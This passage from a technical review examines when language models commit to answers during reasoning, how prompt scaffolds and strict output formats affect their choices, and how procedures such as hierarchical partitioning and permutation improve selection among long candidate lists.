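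Forecasting seems to resemble the maze more than mathematics. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), full reasoning beat forced answers by only 1.9 points. Before reasoning, the model spread its probability over several possible answers, and the reasoning mostly raised its confidence in the one it already favoured.

A scaffold that makes a model express more second thoughts does not necessarily improve its comparison of the options. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of observations, compared correct and incorrect reasoning from eight models. Backtracking and expressions of doubt around the middle of the text were more common when the final answer was wrong. Hard questions may cause both the doubt and the error, so this does not show that reconsidering is harmful.

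### What an early stable answer can mean

A model may settle on an answer early because the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two multiple-choice tests using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, forced answers usually matched the model's final answer from the beginning, well before another model could identify that answer by reading the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond, forced answers came to match the final one only gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1, the other model's ability to identify the answer from the text improved at about the same rate.

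Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than question difficulty. However, they had removed the questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which probably included most of the easy recall questions. This may explain why they saw a smaller effect of difficulty.

The test can also make a model look committed. Inserting the opening of an answer makes the model choose, even if it would otherwise have kept weighing the options, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues show that forced answers can be misleading. At 90 places where the model had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that a different answer was correct. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in only 32.2% of cases. When the model could continue reasoning, it finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time,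 almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%).

Okcu and colleagues tried a similar sentence in the maze, naming the model's second choice as the correct move. Even when the model assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to the move it would eventually choose, the sentence switched the forced answer to the other move in 62.5% of cases. They measured only the immediate answer, so given Zhou and colleagues' result, the model might have later returned to its original choice. Either way, new text can change an answer that stayed the same throughout the model's own text.

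*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two cautions about measurement. First, a forced-answer score depends on the answer wording the researcher supplies, so a preference for "yes" over "no" may not carry over to "affirmative" over "negative". Second, a model set to pick the most probable token every time will reproduce the rest of its own text exactly if it continues from the middle, so an unchanged final answer is not evidence of early commitment.

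A model that really does choose early may still have considered the alternatives, because A₀ comes after the model has processed the whole prompt, though before it has written any reasoning. In the invented trajectory, the model first assesses the sponge in sentence 7, after its commitment point. But the prompt had already described the sponge as soft, so the model could have ruled it out before it started writing.

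Combining forced answers with the swapped-edge test would be more informative. An evaluator would force the model to answer each version of the box prompt before it reasons. If the answer changes from the key to the spoon, the model has used the description without any written reasoning, and its early choice is grounded. If the model names the key both times, it has ignored the decisive fact, and later forced answers will show whether reasoning corrects the choice.

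Pan, Xu and Shen did something similar with images and found signs that models gave too little weight to usable visual evidence. They replaced each image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much the real image added to each option's score. By the end of the reasoning, it added 0.074 to the correct option and only 0.015 to the wrong one, yet the wrong option still ranked first. They then kept the reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks.

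### Early and right, early and wrong

Unchanged answers may be correct ones that needed no reasoning or wrong ones that reasoning failed to correct. Datta and colleagues do not separate the two, but their results show that most unchanged answers on Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. The answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions, while overall accuracy was 5.2%. Even if every correct answer were in the unchanged group, about 87% of that group would be wrong. The paper gives no accuracy for tool selection, so the same calculation is not possible there.

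Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut reasoning off at eleven points, forced an answer at each, and measured how often these answers agreed with the final one. They then compared texts in which agreement was high from the start with texts in which it grew gradually. Another model checked each text for errors such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

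On CommonsenseQA, the texts with an early answer contained 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. When Gai and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 12.5% of the early group still had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual group. The difference in average flaws was small on GPQA (2.78 against 2.50) and on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems (1.14 against 1.05). An early correct answer can thus come with a poor explanation, but the flaw counts measure the quality of the text, not of the choice.

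The automatic check may also have misjudged some texts. In one example from the paper, the question is which idea a man named James would not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour one option and then chose another. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the question seems to require rejecting the option James would favour.

Zhang and colleagues report right and wrong answers separately, but on a very small scale. One of their tasks asked Qwen3-4B whether one sum was larger than another, and it got 54 of 64 questions right. Eight of the ten wrong answers settled before the model stated them, by an average of 18.6 tokens, compared with 31.1 tokens for all settled answers in that task. Eight cases are too few to establish that wrong answers settle closer to the point where the model states them.

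For choices like the one about the box, it would be useful to count how many are right before and after reasoning, wrong before and after, wrong then right, and right then wrong. Suppose models A and B each leave 80 of 100 choices unchanged, but model A is right in 70 of those 80 and model B in only 10. Both models keep their early choices equally often, but a scaffold can do little for model A, while model B needs one that can change a wrong early choice. The models in the household-objects experiment had accuracies near 14%, so they must be closer to model B, if they settle early at all.

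## What an imposed format does to an early choice

A model that first favours the spoon can choose the key only if its reasoning changes that preference. Qian, Ha and colleagues suspected that a scaffold may instead make the first choice harder to change.

### How a slot could fix a choice

If a scaffold has an early slot for a decision and the model fills it with "Action: use the spoon", the model generates every later sentence from text that already contains that decision. People who write down a decision usually go on to defend it, so a model trained on human text will probably continue with reasons for using the spoon.

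The order of answer and reasons determines whether the reasons can matter at all. Let q be the prompt, r the reasons and a the answer. If the reasons come first, the probability of a whole reply is

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r).

If the answer comes first, it is

P(a, r | q) = P(a | q) · P(r | q, a).

In the second case, the answer depends only on the prompt. The reasons can justify it but cannot change it, unless the format requires the model to answer again at the end.

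The scaffold for the taped box names all three objects in step 1, but the choice does not come until step 5. If the scaffold strengthens an early preference, it must do so less directly, for example because the model describes the object it already prefers more favourably than the others.

Besides the order, a format can change what the model has to write about (the slots) and how much it writes. Most experiments change several of these at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

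### The car-wash question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same question under several system prompts. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. One prompt required the STAR format (Situation, Task, Action, Result), which people use to structure answers in job interviews. Another supplied a user profile stating that the car was parked in the driveway.

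In July 2026, Jo ran five of the prompts on Qwen3-8B in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Each cell of the table shows the share of wrong answers in 20 runs.

| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B, native reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, native reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Expert role | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 70% | 100% | 85% |
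| All parts combined | 0% | 100% | 85% |

STAR made a large difference for Sonnet 4.5, and Jo traces it to the Task slot. The model wrote a task about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and about getting the person there in the three wrong runs. The slot improved the decision by making the model state a goal before choosing an action, but it can also carry a mistake in that goal forward.

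After each wrong answer, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of cases with no system prompt but only 67% under STAR. Jo proposes that a complete written argument for walking is harder to abandon. That would support the idea that structure reinforces a choice, but the 67% is two of three cases.

On Qwen3-8B, the same format appeared to do harm. Across 210 runs, including one run per cell that always took the most probable token, the model chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear choice in six. So 95% of its clear choices were wrong, and under STAR all of them were. Jo suggests that the early Action slot locks the choice in, but the model was already wrong in 85% to 100% of runs under the prompts without STAR. Adding STAR to the expert role produced only two more wrong answers per 20 runs, which could easily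 be chance. With native reasoning on, the combined prompt, which also contained STAR, did no worse than no system prompt.

The model may also have favoured walking before it filled the slot. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, to examine 22 runs just before the choice appeared in the text. It reported "walk" in 15 of them, including five of the six that ended with "drive". On unrelated texts it reported "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo calls these results preliminary, but they fit a simpler explanation, that the slot records a preference the question had already produced.

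*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up study by Jo from March 2026, found that STAR's success depended on the rest of the prompt. With the ten-line STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 runs and then in all 100 further runs. When the same STAR instructions were part of a commercial interview-coaching product's system prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

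Jo attributes the failure to the model answering before it reasoned. The long prompt included the instruction "lead with specifics", and in one manual test the model opened its reply with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. A similar pattern appeared less often in the 20-run tests. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them counted as recommending driving. With the first profile, no reply mentioned it, so a correct argument that came too late cannot explain those failures.

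The long prompt differed in other ways too. It told the model to speak as a job candidate, set a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, and added many rules about numbers. No condition changed only the order. The March study also had no run of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score does not show how much STAR helped.

All three studies use the same two-option question, and in most conditions the prompt doesn't state the decisive fact. Repeating the question 210 times shows how reliably one model makes a particular mistake, but not how a format affects choices in general.

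### Early choices without a template

If structure causes early commitment, removing the structure should reduce it. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tried this with models that answer questions about images. Their main template allowed at most five reasoning steps of one or two sentences each, followed by the letter of the answer. They made the models answer after each step and found that models often settled on an answer before the first step or within the first few. They repeated the analysis on four models with no limit on the number or length of steps.

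Without the template, the models wrote more, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B settled on its final answer after an average of 1.3 steps when that answer was right and 1.9 when it was wrong. The version trained for native reasoning took 4.8 and 2.9 steps, respectively. These models therefore commit early even without a template.

This is weaker evidence against the slot hypothesis than it looks, because removing the template tests only a mild form of structure. The template labelled the steps, limited their number and length, and put the answer last, but it had no slot for an early decision and no required content. The step counts are also hard to compare directly, because steps in free text may differ in length from steps in the template.

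The same study shows how often reasoning under the template changed an answer from right to wrong or wrong to right. The counts below are for 436 mathematics problems with diagrams and full written descriptions.

| Qwen3-VL-8B version | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 |
| Native reasoning | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 |

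The ordinary version corrected 96 of its 164 wrong first answers while following the template. A fixed format therefore still allows a good deal of revision, at least in mathematics, where written steps help most.

Models also produce reasoning that supports their early preferences when they write in free text. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) apply the psychological concept of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. They measured a model's initial belief as the probability it gave each option before reasoning. Their measure of how strongly this belief opposed the correct answer is the gold margin with its sign reversed. Most of their analysis concerns Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on CommonsenseQA.

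When Mistral's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, explained its favoured option more and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original answer. Some of this is harmless, since an easy question needs little discussion. But confidently wrong answers also tended to stay wrong, and the ease of a question doesn't justify that.

Wan and colleagues then examined where the errors arose. They used four other models to identify which option each piece of reasoning supported, and checked whether Mistral's final answer agreed. As Mistral's initial belief became more confidently wrong, agreement stayed fairly stable while accuracy fell steadily. Most of the added errors therefore arose in the reasoning, before Mistral drew a conclusion from it.

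These findings give a reason to expect some benefit from a scaffold, because a confident model tends to leave out reasons against the other options, and the box scaffold requires a line about every object. The model could still fill those lines with weak or biased descriptions.

### Answering before reasoning

The slot hypothesis predicts that stating the answer first should lower accuracy. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its prompt has four labelled sections, in which the model gives its answer, lists two or three facts from the text, explains how they support the answer, and then states its final answer. The study compared this prompt with a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt on four yes-or-no tasks in law, medicine and finance, using four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

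| Task | Direct | Step by step | Answer, then justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news | 94.3% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Unfair contract terms | 93.9% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Hearsay evidence | 49.5% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Biomedical research questions | 86.1% | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Average | 80.9% | 78.6% | 83.9% |

The prompt asks for the answer twice, so the second answer can still depend on the reasons. Counting how often the two answers differed would show whether the justification corrected anything. One of the four models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason before replying, so even its first answer may have followed some reasoning.

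When the researchers removed the prompt's instructions on how to present the answer, average accuracy fell to 51.0%, and accuracy on financial news fell to 35.1%. Guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task would give about 50%, so part of the drop may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. If so, the full prompt would have an advantage over looser prompts because it ends with a fixed phrase that the program can read.

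*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, February 2026), a study of images, also found that answering first worked better, at least on its main measure. It paired each photograph, taken from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, with one true statement and two plausible false ones. Models judged each statement separately. The main measure is the share of cases in which a model accepted at least one false statement after accepting the true one, so lower is better.

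For Qwen3-VL-32B in English, this rate was 8% when the model answered before reasoning and 12% when it reasoned first. For AIN, a model specialised in Arabic, the rate in Modern Standard Arabic was 35% when it answered first and 66% when it reasoned first. Gemma-3-27B had a lower rate when it reasoned first in every language setting. In Modern Standard Arabic, for example, its rate was 27% when it answered first and 23% when it reasoned first.

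In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B judged a statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a pictured dish of chicken biryani. When it answered first, it accepted the statement, which was correct according to the dataset. When it reasoned first, it acknowledged that the star anise was visible but rejected the statement because the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. Mousi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from what the image shows to what is culturally typical. But part of the statement is about cooking habits, so the model's objection had some relevance.

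A model can also do well on this measure by rejecting most statements, because it will then accept few false ones. The F1 score balances the two kinds of error. Qwen3-VL-32B had an F1 score of 0.93 in English with either order. Fanar-Oryx, another model focused on Arabic, had a higher F1 score in Modern Standard Arabic when it reasoned first (0.78 against 0.76), even though its rate of accepting false statements rose from 11% to 34%.

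The value of reasoning depends partly on how good the first answer is. Let p be the accuracy before reasoning, f the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)f − pb.

The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B started at 62% accuracy on the diagram problems. It then corrected 59% of its wrong answers and changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 15 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 4 points, and one that started at about 84% would break even.

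Those rates come from mathematics and will differ elsewhere, but the formula helps explain the results of Qian, Wang and colleagues. Their step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy on the three tasks where direct answers were right 86% to 94% of the time, and made almost no difference on the hearsay task. Protecting the first answer is useful when it is usually right, but would have helped little in the household-objects experiment, where accuracies were near 14%.

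### The dispute over strict output formats

Developers often require a model to reply in a format that software can read, such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. An answer field works much like a slot in a scaffold. The debate about whether such formats harm reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported large drops in performance on several reasoning tasks.

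In one case the cause was clearly the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, it put the answer field before the reason field in every reply. In effect, it answered directly and then explained its answer. Structured formats did better on tasks that involve choosing from a list. On a test with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, and on the other classification tasks it was competitive with free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some selection errors.

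*Say What You Mean*, by Kurt, disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that develops structured generation. Later studies tried to separate asking for a format from enforcing it through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model reasoned freely before formatting its answer. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when a format was requested but not enforced, and GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points on logic puzzles.

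*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss evidently depends on the model, so developers would have to measure it on the model they plan to use.

Strict formats can also leave too little room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell to 10% when it had to reply through a function call, a message containing only named values for another program. The model wrote a median of 328 tokens, compared with 752 under a CoT prompt, and usually included no reasoning before the values. Letting it reason first and format later recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models may use much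 of their capacity on the format and produce a wrong answer that passes every format check.

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue that enforcing a format does no harm if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Let P be the probability of the correct answer without enforcement. At each token of that answer, add up the probabilities of all the tokens the format allows, and let Z be the product of these sums. If the format permits the correct answer, enforcement changes its probability to P / Z, which cannot be lower than P because Z is at most 1.

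Suppose each name is one token and, for the box, a model gives "key" a probability of 0.50, "spoon" 0.30 and "knife", which is not on the list, 0.20. If the format allows only the listed objects, Z is 0.80, and the probabilities rise to 0.625 for the key and 0.375 for the spoon. The key is still 1.67 times as probable as the spoon, so the gold margin over the spoon has not changed. Enforcing the format removes an invalid answer but does not improve the comparison between the valid ones.

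The proof covers only the answer, with the reasoning held fixed. Nguyen and colleagues show that a format that also prescribes the reasoning, as a scaffold does, can help or hurt. It must help if it allows only good reasoning and must hurt if it excludes all good reasoning. Real formats allow both good and bad reasoning, and in the researchers' experiments they helped only when the prescribed steps were useful.

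### Holding the length constant

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) has the best controls of the studies here, although it did not test a scaffold. The experiment used Llama-3.1-70B as an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps and can call tools. The agent searched for evidence to answer 100 HotpotQA questions, with 10 runs per question in each of three conditions. At the third step, one group of runs was told to commit to a reasoning strategy, a second received neutral filler text with the same number of tokens, and a third received nothing. All three groups continued from the same earlier steps.

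| Measure | No addition | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Share of distinct action sequences | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |

The instruction made the agent's behaviour more uniform across runs. The number of steps varied 28% less than under the filler, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.32). A prompt can therefore make a model work more consistently without making its answers measurably better or worse.

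The instruction's effect appears larger when compared with the filler than with no added text. Compared with no added text, the instruction reduced variation by only 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The filler seems to have increased variation somewhat, although that difference was not significant either. Without the filler, the experiment could not have separated the effect of the instruction's meaning from the effect of adding text.

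The agent was already right about 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks where first choices are usually wrong. The instruction was also about a strategy for finding evidence, while early commitment in the box example means settling on a particular object. Mehta and Datta matched the length of the added text but not the length of what the agent wrote afterward.

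The same design would suit the box scaffold. One group of runs would get the five steps as written, a second would get the same steps with the choice moved to the top, and a third would get neutral text of equal length. All three would have the same limit on output tokens. If putting the choice early causes the harm, the second group should correct fewer wrong first choices than the first group. If both groups correct about as many as the third, the prescribed steps have not helped, wherever the choice appears.

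## How candidates are compared, and prompts that restructure the comparison

To correct a wrong first choice, a model has to pick out the right candidate from the rest. With three objects beside a box, it has few candidates to compare, but an assistant choosing a diagnosis or a software tool may face hundreds. A longer list can reveal weaknesses in how the model compares candidates that wouldn't show up with only a few.

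### Longer lists, lower accuracy

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues gave models numbered lists of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 candidates and asked for the number of the one correct candidate. The two main tasks were to find the passage relevant to a HotpotQA question and to find the diagnosis that fits a hospital record from the MIMIC database. Four other tasks covered web search results, subject labels for scientific papers, product categories and exam questions. Each task had 200 questions. Most of the models were open-weight ones from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families.

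Accuracy fell in every task as the candidate lists grew. In a larger run with 1,000 HotpotQA questions, going from 5 to 160 candidates lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini. The commercial model GPT-5.4 declined less on diagnoses, from 98.5% at 5 candidates to 77.5% at 160, but fell to 49.0% at 640. With 640 candidates, the three open-weight models got at most about 9% right.

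Some decline in accuracy is unavoidable as the number of candidates grows. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time with 5 candidates and 0.6% with 160, and a longer list is more likely to contain a distractor that closely resembles the answer.

Longer lists also make prompts longer, and models often handle longer prompts less well. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of neutral text. Across six amounts of added text, average accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 6.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 0.4 for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, it fell by 3.6, 6.5 and 2.5 points for the same three models. Adding candidates had a much larger effect, lowering Phi-4-mini's accuracy on that task from 85% to 9%.

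The added text was easy to ignore, however, because it repeated one short passage stating that it contained nothing relevant. Even the largest amount added fewer tokens than 155 extra short diagnoses did (about 9,400). In a second control, longer descriptions of the distractors lengthened the 160-candidate prompt from about 13,100 to 20,100 tokens but did not consistently reproduce the decline. Prompt length may therefore explain some of the loss on medical records, but it explains little of the loss on HotpotQA.

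### What the shrinking margin shows

The gold margin (the correct candidate's score minus the strongest distractor's) shrank as the lists grew. As the number of candidates on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the margin, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini.

Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the correct candidate, because its score dropped sharply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. But the scores are log probabilities, and the candidates' probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the same pattern could appear even if the model's evaluation of each candidate stayed the same.

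Suppose a model gives each object beside the box a weight, and chooses an object with a probability equal to its share of the total. With five objects, the key has a weight of 60, the strongest distractor has 20, and the other three have 20 between them. The key's probability is 0.60 and the strongest distractor's is 0.20. Adding 155 objects, including a comb with a weight of 50 and 154 others with a combined weight of 90, raises the total to 240. The key's probability drops to 0.25, and the comb becomes the strongest distractor at 0.21. The difference in natural log probability between the key and the strongest distractor shrinks from 1.10 to 0.18, almost entirely because the key's log probability fell, even though the model gives every original object the same weight as before.

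A shrinking margin is thus weak evidence that the model compares candidates less well on long lists. Reordering the candidates is a better test because the candidates themselves stay the same.

### The advantage of coming first

The models chose candidates near the top of the list disproportionately often. With 160 diagnoses, 81% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices came from the first fifth of the list, as did 69% of Phi-4-mini's and 46% of Qwen3-30B's. The correct answers were spread evenly, so an accurate model would have made about 20% of its choices from that fifth. The pattern remained when Lin and colleagues gave the early candidates high numbers and the late ones low numbers, so a bias towards small numbers cannot by itself explain it.

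Attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its text, does not easily explain the preference for early candidates either. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini directed more of it to the later candidates, yet both models chose early candidates too often.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the right answer could displace a distractor that already ranked first. They scored a list of distractors, noted which ranked first, then inserted the right answer at different positions and scored the list again. In the main version, with Llama-3.1-8B and 80 HotpotQA candidates, the right answer became less probable the later it appeared, and the original top distractor more often stayed first. Other models showed the same trend on another dataset, although some of the stronger ones recovered slightly when the right answer came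 near the end.

In the box example, a model that picks the spoon when the key isn't listed might switch if the key is added in second place, but not in seventieth. "Early" here means early in the prompt, not in the reasoning text, but the two effects could reinforce each other if a model leans towards an object near the top and then writes reasons for choosing it.

### What a CoT prompt changed

A CoT prompt raised accuracy but left both problems largely in place, as the gold margin still shrank and the early candidates still dominated. Accuracy still fell substantially as the list grew. Lin and colleagues found similar declines on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B when they had the models criticise their first choice, gave them worked examples, or showed them two candidates at a time and combined the results.

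This result is mixed by the criteria set out earlier for a better comparison. The prompt passed on accuracy but did poorly on the margin and the slope, perhaps because the model reasons better about the candidates it discusses but mostly discusses the ones it already favoured.

Counting the comparisons in the reasoning text would help check this. *AbductionBench* divides the number of places where a reasoning text compares candidates by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n candidates. Three candidates make 3 pairs, eight make 28, and 160 make 12,720. A reasoning text of ordinary length could not cover 12,720 pairs, though a model may also compare candidates without writing anything down.

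Lin and colleagues used a general CoT prompt, so their result does not rule out that a scaffold requiring a line about every candidate could help. With 160 candidates, such a scaffold would produce a very long text, and the model would still have to choose from a list at the end.

### Two procedures that split up the comparison

Two procedures did better than a CoT prompt on both problems. They change the information the model receives in each call (one run of the model on one prompt) instead of telling it how to reason.

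Hierarchical partitioning works like a knockout tournament:

1. Split the candidates into small groups.
2. Ask the model to choose one candidate from each group.
3. Put the winners in a new list, and repeat until one candidate remains.

Permutation-based inference gives the model the full list in several different orders:

1. Shuffle the list several times.
2. Ask the model to choose one candidate from each shuffled list.
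3. Collect the different winners. If every list produced the same one, that is the answer.
4. Otherwise, ask the model to choose among the winners.

A candidate that won one shuffled list enters the final comparison on the same terms as one that won four, so this last step is not a majority vote.

Suppose eight objects lie beside the box, listed in the order spoon, candle, towel, cup, sponge, sock, key and ribbon. A model that reads the whole list might choose the spoon because it comes first. If the list is split into groups of four, the model might choose the spoon from the first group and the key from the second, then choose the key over the spoon in a final comparison, which takes three calls. If the model instead reads the whole list in three shuffled orders, it might choose the key twice and the spoon once, then the key in the final comparison, which takes four calls.

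| Procedure for eight objects | Model calls | Object descriptions read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list once | 1 | 8 |
| Groups of four | 3 | 10 |
| Groups of two | 7 | 14 |
| Three shuffles, one winner | 3 | 24 |
| Three shuffles, two winners | 4 | 26 |
| Every possible pair | 28 | 56 |

The two procedures fail in different ways. Under grouping, the key is eliminated if it lands in the same group as the spoon and the model picks the spoon. Under shuffling, the key can reach the final by winning just one of the three lists, but it must then beat every other candidate that won a list.

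### The gain and its cost

Lin and colleagues report that both procedures improved accuracy by roughly 20 points on HotpotQA and MIMIC with 160 candidates. Their cost analysis gives more exact figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list once | 57.5% | 1 | 2.46 |
| Permutation | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.74 |
| Hierarchy | 71.0% | 42 | 6.04 |

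In this run, permutation gained 19.0 points and hierarchy gained 13.5. Hierarchy's 42 calls per question fits groups of five, which need 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. Permutation's average of 5.76 calls fits five shuffles per question, plus a final call for 76% of the questions. Hierarchy took less time despite making more calls because the software ran the groups in each round together.

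Hierarchy also increases the number of calls much more than the number of candidate descriptions the model reads. With groups of five, the model reads 201 descriptions over the four rounds, compared with 160 in a single pass and at least 800 with five shuffles, though it has to read the question again in every call.

The paper reports a 19-point gain from permutation, but in a check with five random seeds, also with Llama-3.1-8B and 160 HotpotQA candidates, permutation's average accuracy was 54.4%, below the 57.5% for a single pass. The gain therefore needs replication.

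Even at face value, the gains may come partly from extra computation rather than better comparison. Lin and colleagues did not run the model several times on the unshuffled list and combine the answers. That control would probably keep much of the preference for early candidates, since the order would not change, but how much accuracy it would recover is unknown without a test. Hierarchy is stronger evidence of better comparison because the model reads each candidate only slightly more than once on average.

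Lin and colleagues also report larger gold margins and less bias towards early positions in the final stage of both procedures. Part of this is automatic, because the final stage has only a few candidates and margins are larger on short lists.

Both procedures still lose accuracy as the list grows. To reach 71.0% accuracy over four rounds, hierarchy must keep the right candidate about 92% of the time per round, on average. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones, perhaps because larger groups require fewer rounds, and so give fewer chances to eliminate the right candidate.

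If each shuffle in the permutation method had an independent 57.5% chance of success, the right passage would win at least one of five shuffles 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was much lower, so either the shuffles tended to fail on the same questions or the model often chose wrongly in the final comparison among the winners. Lin and colleagues found that as lists grew longer, the right candidate more often faced rivals in the final comparison, which made that comparison decisive.

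### Comparing aspect by aspect

Older methods tried to improve the comparison by changing what the model writes. Most also use more calls than the prompts they are compared with, and extra calls can help regardless of structure. For example, *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) reports that a memory that suggested tools to an agent raised its score from 0.545 to 0.603 on one model and from 0.579 to 0.620 on another, but lowered it from 0.588 to 0.554 on a third. Adding one instruction, to try the available tools before answering or giving up, worked better than the memory on two of the three models.

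*Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SC², which compares two texts in a table. The model first lists aspects to compare, then writes for each one what is true only of the first text, what is true only of the second, and what the two share. For the key and the spoon, the aspect "material" would have rigid steel in the shared column, and "edge" would have a different entry for each object.

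The table is meant to keep a model from contradicting itself, for example by first describing rigidity as common to both objects and later counting it as an advantage of the spoon. SC² has the model write eight versions of the table, then runs a knockout tournament in which a model repeatedly picks the more consistent of two tables. The final choice uses the winning table.

Yan and colleagues tested SC² on five datasets with about 250 to 290 pairs each, including pairs of summaries, chatbot replies and news articles. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the tables, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made the choice. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 60.9% for a direct prompt, 64.1% for a step-by-step prompt, 65.5% for a majority vote among eight step-by-step answers, and 67.8% for SC².

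The table alone did not produce this gain. When the model wrote only one table and there was no tournament, accuracy was about the same as for the baselines. In a separate cost analysis, a randomly selected table gave 63% accuracy and the tournament winner gave 71%. A scaffold resembles the one-table version, because the model fills in the scaffold's headings once and then chooses.

SC²'s advantage shrinks further after accounting for the number of calls. It uses at least 16 calls per pair (eight for the tables, seven for the tournament and one for the choice), while the majority vote uses eight. Yan and colleagues therefore ran another test on 100 pairs that used GPT-4 for every step and gave both methods the same number of calls and the same worked examples. With five examples, the results were as follows.

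| Total calls | Majority vote | SC² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| 15 | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| 24 | 79.6% | 81.2% |

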